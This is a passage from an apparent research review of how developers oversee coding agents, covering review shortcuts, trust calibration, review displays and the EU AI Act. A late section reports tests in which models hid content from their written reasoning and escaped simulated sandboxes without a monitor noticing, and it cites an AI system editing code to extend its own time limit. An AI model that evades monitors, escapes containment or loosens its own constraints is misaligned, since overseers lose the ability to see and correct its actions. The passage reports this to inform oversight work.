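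How much developers reviewed depended on the work. One approved every line, because colleagues might ask in a meeting exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes built only for demonstration, which seems sensible as long as the prototype doesn't become the product.

For other work, the developers used four shortcuts:

- *Checking the plan instead of the code.* This assumes the agent did only what it planned, but the shop's agent also changed a test.
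- *Treating passed tests as proof.* This saves the most reading but can't reveal a silent defect. One developer thought that people could stop reading the code altogether if they took full responsibility for the tests. They would then have to think of the yen test themselves.
- *Skimming.* One developer looked through the names of the code's functions for any that seemed unnecessary, which can reveal something extra but is less likely to reveal something missing.
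- *Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects.* One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit". Another trusted a report more if two agents gave similar answers, although both could have made the same wrong assumption.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which is fair because nobody can read everything. But a reviewer who trusts an agent most on unfamiliar subjects checks least where they are least able to notice a mistake.

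### More pull requests than reviewers can read

On many teams, a colleague also has to review the pull request, and reviewers now have more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per developer. By the end of the study, it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

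| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Typical size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by software | 19% | 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests, and the typical one was 1.7 times as long, so careful review would have meant reading roughly three and a half times as much changed code. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. Some of those silent approvals may have followed careful reading, and the automated reviewers may already have raised the obvious points.

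Quality didn't visibly decline. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But people only undo or fix the errors they notice, so if the shop merged the faulty discount rule, it would count as a success by these measures until somebody complained about a price in yen.

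Similar growth has occurred at Meta, where changes per developer rose by 51% in one year and lines per change by 106%, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026). Together, that is about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling.

Evidence is mixed on how fast AI-written pull requests get through review. He and colleagues found that at one company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than comparable changes by the same developers. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's in every month it examined. The two studies also defined AI-written code differently, since He and colleagues used the company's own label, while *3100 Opinions* counted pull requests from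 accounts it classified as agents.

That study also found that more agent-written pull requests now get some review. The share merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for pull requests written by people. But a recorded review can be very brief.

Reviewing agents' code may also take more discussion. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in open-source projects and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of messages about AI-generated code than about code written by people.

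### What a review screen can add

A better display could help reviewers in several ways, but researchers have rarely measured whether people then find more errors.

Putting evidence beside each claim didn't clearly help people catch wrong answers in experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

A display can also compare the whole change with the request. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCTIC, a system at Meta that infers what the developer wanted from sources such as their conversation with the agent, then scores how far the code departs from it, from 0 to 100. When developers revised a change, those who saw the score reduced it by 5.76 points more than those who didn't. The developers who saw it had chosen to use the new display, so they may have been more careful anyway. A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors.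 ARCTIC might flag that the shop's agent had changed a test, but it would have no basis for flagging the rounding if the developer had never mentioned yen.

Extra material also takes time to read. In a randomised trial reported in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviews took longer when an AI model suggested code in response to reviewers' comments, because the reviewers felt responsible for checking the suggestions as well. The team then collapsed the suggestions by default on the reviewer's screen.

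Dissanayake and colleagues suggest marking which requirements the tests don't cover, but they haven't tested this. It seems the most promising idea for silent defects, because in 34 of the 43 tasks where one remained, nobody had run a test that could reveal it. A general warning isn't enough, since everyone in that study knew that the checks covered only basic behaviour. The shop's developer would need something more specific, such as "43 tests passed. None uses yen." Software could produce that line by comparing the currencies in the shop's settings with those in the tests. A similar warning would be harder to produce for an unwritten requirement.

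Large code changes are easier to handle in parts. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) worked with developers to design a display that starts with an overview, then narrows to single files and short pieces of code. It groups changes and marks the risk of each file and line. Of 43 practitioners who watched an animated demonstration, 63% expected the display to reduce their overall effort. They didn't review any code with it, so we don't know whether they would have found more errors.

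The order in which reviewers see files may affect what they catch. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) examined 330,000 pull requests and found that files shown later in a review were more likely to contain bugs that were found afterwards. Reviewers may have been tired or hurried by then, though the files could also differ in other ways. Very small pull requests weren't necessarily safer, possibly because they gave reviewers too little context. For example, if the shop's database change conflicted with its new invoice page but the two went to separate small reviews, neither reviewer would see the conflict.

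Displays can also direct attention to the riskiest code, if the software can identify it. ARCTIC lists the parts of a change that most need a person's attention. Maddila and colleagues tested it on 208 changes in which human reviewers had found a real problem. Its top five suggestions included the location of the problem in about 10% of these changes, compared with 3% for Meta's existing AI reviewer. A developer who read only the suggested parts would have missed most of the problems.

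Reviewers have disliked some early versions of risk highlighting. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) reports 48 negative comments and seven positive ones after the highlighting was added to a review tool. People complained that it marked test files and routine code. It could also mark code that made a change look safer, without distinguishing it from code that made the change look riskier. The people who commented may not be typical, but a reviewer who keeps seeing irrelevant highlights will probably start to ignore them.

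Sorting whole changes by risk has been tested on a much larger scale. Adams and colleagues describe a Meta system that approves low-risk changes automatically and sends the rest to people. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Compared with other changes, those it reviewed caused serious incidents one-fiftieth as often, and developers undid them a third as often. Much of that difference is expected, because the system selects changes that look safe.

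The method is meant to give reviewers more time for risky changes, but Adams and colleagues don't measure whether reviewers find more errors in them. It also depends on the risk score. A twelve-line repair to the shop's discount rule might well be scored as low-risk, and then nobody would review it.

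## Does seeing more of what agents do lead people to trust them rightly?

Nobody can check everything, so a developer who supervises agents has to accept some of their work on trust. In some experiments, people who saw more of an agent's work judged better when to rely on it. In others, they became more confident without becoming more accurate, or saw so much that they judged worse.

### Too much trust and too little

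Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their terms, trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, overtrust is trust that exceeds this, and distrust is trust that falls short of it.

Suppose the online shop's agent has correctly repaired a dozen discount rules, all for prices in euros. The developer now trusts it too much and merges the thirteenth repair, which affects prices in yen, without opening the diff. After customers complain, the developer trusts the agent too little, starts rereading every line it writes, and spends an afternoon on changes that were never likely to be wrong, such as spelling corrections on the help page.

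Trust can also be right on average but wrong in nearly every case. Lee and See use the word *resolution* for how finely a person's trust follows differences in what a system can do. If an agent makes 100 changes and gets 95% of the 70 routine ones right but only 60% of the 30 that involve currencies, its overall success rate is 84.5%. A developer who expects every change to have about an 85% chance of being right will check the routine changes too much and the currency changes too little. A dashboard that shows only the overall rate would not correct this.

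Trust ratings, such as those that barely changed with ParallelPilot, don't show whether people trust an agent rightly. To find that out, an experimenter needs to know how often people accept correct work and how often they accept wrong work.

### What more visibility does to trust

Suppose the developer accepts 80% of the agent's correct changes and 50% of its wrong ones, and then gets a display that shows more of the agent's work. These invented figures show how that might turn out:

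| Effect of the new display | Correct changes accepted | Wrong changes accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Trust becomes better calibrated | 90% | 25% | 65 points |
| Trust rises without cause | 95% | 65% | 30 points |
| The developer is overloaded | 70% | 60% | 10 points |

Seeing more of an agent's work helps people trust it rightly when they see something that differs between good and bad work, such as the line "Changed the expected price in one test". If good and bad work look equally thorough, seeing more raises trust without cause. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. The green ticks that made people more confident in wrong answers probably worked the same way. Even when the useful line is shown, the developer is overloaded if it appears among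 two hundred others.

Researchers found each of these patterns, or something close to it, in automated systems that made recommendations, before coding agents existed.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which people directed simulated robot vehicles with the help of software that recommended two plans for each mission. The software's first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions. People chose better and trusted the software more when it showed more of its reasoning. Their workload and response times didn't rise.

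Showing people more of an agent's reasoning doesn't always help, though. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) asked people to guide a convoy with a route planner that was right 66% of the time. Each person saw none of the planner's reasoning, some of it, or a fuller version. Those who saw some did better than those who saw none and were less likely to follow bad advice. Those who saw the fuller version did worse than those who saw some, and followed more bad advice.

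A simple display can overload people too. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 3,800 people who used a model to estimate apartment prices. Participants who could see how the model worked were better at predicting its estimates when it used only a few factors. But they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had more to take in.

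The systems in these experiments each gave one recommendation at a time, whereas a coding agent may take a hundred actions before it reports anything. Overload is therefore likely to be a bigger problem with agents.

Making people think before they accept an AI's advice can work better than explaining more to them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that did this, for example by having people decide for themselves first. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. A company that chooses its displays by asking users which they prefer may therefore reject the most effective ones.

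### A test with a personal agent

*What Did It Actually Do?* (Peng and Li, 2026) is the closest test of visibility and trust with current agents. It examines people's views of OpenClaw, an agent that works on its user's computer and accepts add-ons ("skills") written by other people.

The researchers first interviewed 16 people, some with little technical knowledge and some who had set up such agents themselves. Twelve knew that skills could be risky but had no clear idea what one could do. One didn't know whether to imagine an extension, a script or "just a smarter prompt". Several had assumed the agent would stop and ask before each important step.

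Few of the interviewees inspected a skill before trusting it. They went by how popular it was, whether the tutorial looked professional, or whether a friend who understood computers had recommended it. None of these depends on what the skill does, so trust based on them can match the skill's reliability only by luck. The interviewees wanted to know afterwards what the agent had changed and what was still there, more than they wanted extra warnings.

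Peng and Li then designed AgentTrace, a mock-up whose five linked views show the order of events, the files and services the agent touched, the permissions it had for each action, what prompted each action, and which changes remain after the task. Twelve other people examined three prepared cases using both AgentTrace and a chat-style summary with a simplified log. In one case, the user had asked an agent to "get this Python project running", and the agent had also edited the settings file that the terminal loads whenever it opens.

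| Average | Summary and log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions found, out of 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Quality of the clean-up plan, out of 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Felt in control, out of 7 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| Confidence in judging safety, out of 7 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| "Calibrated trust", out of 7 | 3.3 | 5.2 |

With the summary, people often understood that the task had succeeded but missed its side effects. Their clean-up plans were also vague, such as uninstalling the program, whereas with AgentTrace they named particular files, packages and background tasks. For a supervisor, finding nearly twice as many risky actions matters more than answering factual questions.

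The last row is weaker evidence than its label suggests, because participants rated their own trust and nobody compared the ratings with how reliable the agent was. All three cases also contained risky actions, and participants knew to look for them, so the study can't show whether AgentTrace would also make people suspicious of a harmless session, which would be poor calibration too. Even with AgentTrace, participants missed about a quarter of the risky actions while feeling considerably more confident.

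Participants' comments suggest that AgentTrace helped them identify risks rather than just reassuring them. One person said the summary only showed that the task had worked, whereas with AgentTrace "I could actually tell what I should worry about." A follow-up study could test this by mixing safe and unsafe sessions and asking people which ones they would accept.

### Full access that nobody could use

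AgentTrace selects and arranges what people see. A company can instead give people access to everything. *Bulldozers in the Forest* (paddo, 2026) describes a software project in which agents wrote directly to the tracker, the shared list of tasks, and the team invited everyone to look at it, including an outside supplier.

The tracker grew to hundreds of tickets with thousands of discussion threads. Dozens of tickets were duplicates or cancelled, and dozens more recorded changes to their own requirements. paddo and the agents averaged about 150 commits a day, weekends included, so a plan someone read on Friday was out of date by Monday. "All of it was honest. None of it was readable," paddo writes. People were unhappy, felt less in control than before, and couldn't tell whether the project was on schedule, the one thing they all wanted to know.

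paddo now proposes a separate view for each audience. Engineers and agents keep the tracker. The project manager gets milestones, risks and decisions, the supplier gets a list of what each side owes the other, and the sponsor gets the state of each milestone with the evidence for it. A script works out that state from the plan, the tracker and the code, and an AI model only writes the sentences. A closed ticket counts as a claim, and a milestone closes only when a person confirms it. "Insufficient evidence" is an acceptable answer.

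That last rule is useful for calibration because it stops readers from mistaking silence for progress. In its first run, the system found places where the team's sources disagreed, which nobody had noticed on the full board. But it had run only once, and nobody outside the team had read the results. paddo warns that a tidier view can look like concealment to people who are already unhappy, unless the evidence is one click away.

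### One error passed through three agents

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 problems in communication between people and agents, drawn from experience of building agents and from earlier research, not from an experiment. The user needs to know what the agent can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, what side effects it has had and whether it has reached the goal. The agent needs to know the user's goal, their preferences and what to do differently next time. The remaining problems affect every exchange: how the user can verify the agent's behaviour, how the agent can stay consistent, how much detail to give and which earlier conversations still matter.

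Bansal and colleagues add that all this becomes harder when several agents work together with different roles, permissions and information. The shop shows why. Suppose the developer asks an orchestrator to add a 10% sale:

| Step | What happens | What the dashboard shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The orchestrator asks agent A how the shop formats its prices | Research: running |
| 2 | A looks at ten recent orders, all in euros, and writes "Prices have two decimal places" in the shared notes | Research: done |
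| 3 | B reads the note and writes code that rounds sale prices to two decimal places | Code: done |
| 4 | C checks B's code against the note and approves it | Review: passed |
| 5 | The orchestrator tells the developer, "The sale is ready. All three agents agree on the price format." | Ready to merge |

Every entry on the dashboard is accurate, and the orchestrator's report is true. The sale will still charge Japanese customers impossible prices.

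Suppose a customer complains and the developer looks for the cause. The faulty line is in B's diff, but B followed its instructions. The error began with A, which never touched the code. Correcting only B's line would leave the note to mislead the next agent that reads it. The orchestrator also contributed, by asking A about "prices" without mentioning currencies and by telling C to check against the note. Each of the three sessions looks sensible when read on its own.

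To find the cause, the developer needs a record of which agent first made the claim, what evidence that agent had, which agents used the claim, and whether any of them checked it against anything except the note. AgentTrace has a similar view for a single agent, showing what prompted each action. Some of Peng and Li's participants found that view harder to grasp than the other views, and a version for several agents would have more links to show.

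The agreement in step 5 is also misleading. Suppose A makes a mistake in 10% of such notes, and a check by either of the other agents would catch half of the mistakes. If both check independently, 2.5% of the notes lead to a faulty sale (0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5), compared with 10% if both rely on the note. In either case, when a mistake gets through, the developer sees all three agents agree.

Agents check each other less once they have reason to trust each other. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured how often AI models used resources to verify a teammate's work. The more capable models checked a teammate with a good record roughly 60 to 85% less than the same models did without any memory of that record. Less capable models hardly changed. In the shop, if B and C each checked a quarter as often, they would each catch 12.5% of A's mistakes, and about 7.7% of the notes would lead to a faulty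 sale.

Checking less isn't necessarily wrong. In the same study, the agents that kept verifying everything spent more, hesitated longer and failed more often from indecision than from misplaced trust. But the label "Review: passed" covers both a careful check and a quick one, and its meaning can change over time. *Trust Between AI Agents* found that agents checked more again after a failure and regained trust only gradually. So the developer would need to know what C did before approving the code.

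Like any short report, the orchestrator's report in the shop omits important details, here that A looked at only ten orders and that C used A's note as its standard. Mitchell and colleagues point out that when models act as planners, workers and evaluators, their exchanges can obscure important information before any person sees a result.

### A display for the orchestrator's work

Zhou (2025), in *OrchVis*, proposes a display for this situation, illustrated with a planned trip to San Francisco. The orchestrator turns the user's request into goals, such as a flight, a hotel and an itinerary, and the user can correct them before work starts. Each goal comes with conditions that software can check. While the agents work, the display shows progress towards each goal and hides the individual tasks unless the user opens them. If the flight clashes with an evening show, OrchVis highlights both,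 suggests repairs with their likely cost and risk, and pauses only the affected work.

OrchVis reports whether each goal has been met, along with a score:

score = (hard conditions met / all hard conditions) + λ × (soft conditions met / all soft conditions)

Hard conditions are requirements, soft ones are preferences, and λ (lambda) sets how much the preferences count. With λ at 0.5, a plan that meets every requirement and half the preferences scores 1.25, and so does a plan that breaks one requirement in four but meets every preference. The separate yes-or-no result matters more to the user because the score doesn't always show whether a plan breaks a requirement.

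Highlighting conflicts is a good way to direct attention, but it wouldn't have helped the shop's developer, because A, B and C didn't conflict. When agents copy an error from one another, there is no conflict to highlight. OrchVis could have caught the error only if somebody had made whole-number yen prices one of the conditions. Zhou describes a design and leaves user studies for later, so nobody yet knows whether people would supervise better with OrchVis.

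### Reasoning that no display can show

All of these displays depend on what the agents write down or do. No interface can show reasoning that was never written down, and models have become better at working things out without writing the steps.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests new models before release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes *monitorability* as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. According to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

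*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, describes a test of how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take about six minutes.

In the shop's log, the developer could at least find the line "Prices have two decimal places, so round to cents". If a model makes the same assumption without writing it down, a careful reader can still find the error in the code, but no sentence points to it. The omission also affects trust, because a developer may take a short trace with no sign of doubt as evidence that the task was simple, when in fact the model did the difficult part without recording it.

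Models can also control what they write in their reasoning. When AISI told them to leave out particular content, recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty doing it over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while another program monitored their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off.

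The monitor in that test was software that checked the actions continuously. AISI didn't test people, but a developer who reads a tenth of the log is unlikely to do better. AISI still considers monitoring useful, though it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Supervisors therefore have reason to rely less on the agent's account of its thinking and more on evidence from outside the agent, such as the shop's currency settings.

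### Blame without control

Some researchers think better displays don't address the main problem. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that companies rely on users to keep AI safe without giving them the means to do so. Part of their evidence comes from a computational biology lab whose staff give agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary research tasks and then examine the results and logs.

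Passi and Singh say that effective oversight needs adequate knowledge of what the system can do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over it, and intervention in time. Of these, a display supplies only observation. Their example is The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone reading a log could see that edit, but would need to know what the limit was for to recognize that the edit was wrong.

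People who have to answer for a system they can't control risk becoming "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. More visibility can make their position worse. Suppose the shop's owners give the developer a complete record of what every agent does, 50 pull requests a day and no power to delay a release. After the yen error, the developer can't say that nobody could have known, because the owners can point to the line in the record and say that the developer should have.

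Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that the duty of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who are constantly told to review and double-check but given hardly any means to do it well. They want employers to train people to recognise their own fatigue, rotate them before their attention fails and give them chances to keep up their skills. Samir Passi is an author of both works and of the interview study with 17 developers described earlier, so the three sources aren't independent.

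Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, looked for the same imbalance in 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. They noted which safeguards each document clearly described:

| Safeguard | Documents, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Records for monitoring the agent's actions | 37 |
| Where in the work somebody can stop the agent | 6 |
| Checks by something independent of the agent | 4 |
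| Ways to repair the damage | 2 |
| Ways for people affected to challenge an action | 1 |

Companies may have the other safeguards in their products without describing them in public. Shi and DiFranzo also chose unusually detailed documents, so the sample isn't typical. But the gap is wide, and it supports their worry that a company could offer a good record of what an agent did instead of any way to stop it or put things right. The customers in Japan, who never chose to use an agent, would have no access to the record anyway.

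### Why time and authority aren't enough either

As the critics say, no display can give a developer the power to delay a release, but more time and authority would achieve little without better tools. With an extra hour a day for reading, the shop's developer could read about 14,000 words at average speed, which is the output from about six average prompts in Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions. The developer would still have to choose what to read, and could choose badly.

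Good tools can also reduce the time and expertise that supervision takes. Peng and Li's participants included people with little technical background, and the group as a whole found more risky actions when the display gathered lasting changes in one place. Software can also do some of the monitoring. *CURA* (2026) describes an alarm for agents that operate a computer, which combines several signals from the agent's activity into a running risk score and sets its threshold to limit false alarms. People can then give each alarm more attention than they could give every step.

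Passi and Singh ask the companies that build agents to make it easier to connect a result with the work behind it, to offer practical controls before a task starts, and to choose what to show according to the task and the user. They also want deliberate pauses where a small mistake could grow. They ask the organisations that use agents to provide time, training and authority for supervisors, access to records after an incident, independent review, and clear procedures for reporting failures. The shop's developer would need something from both lists, such as a display that flags the untested currency and the right to hold back the sale until someone has tested it.

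### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act turns part of this argument into law. Article 14 says that companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for signs of trouble
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
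- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The required measures depend on the risks, the setting and how independently the system works. The company that supplies the system must build in some of them and may leave others to the organisation that uses it. Article 26 also requires that organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The law already covers much of what Passi and Singh ask for, although it doesn't specify how much time overseers should have for each decision. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind do little to address whether overseers can realistically do what is expected of them at each decision.

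Most coding agents probably fall outside these duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is on a list that includes education, employment and the administration of justice. An agent that fixes a shop's discounts wouldn't normally qualify, but one that ranks job applicants would.

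Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Act's approach to oversight suits agents badly, because agents are meant to work largely without people. Lawmakers wrote the Act before agents were in wide use and assumed a system's risks would stay fairly stable once it was in service. An agent can take on new tools and tasks from one day to the next, so an overseer's understanding of what it can do may soon be out of date.

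The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The duties for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026. In June 2026, the Council of the EU gave final approval to delaying them until 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028.
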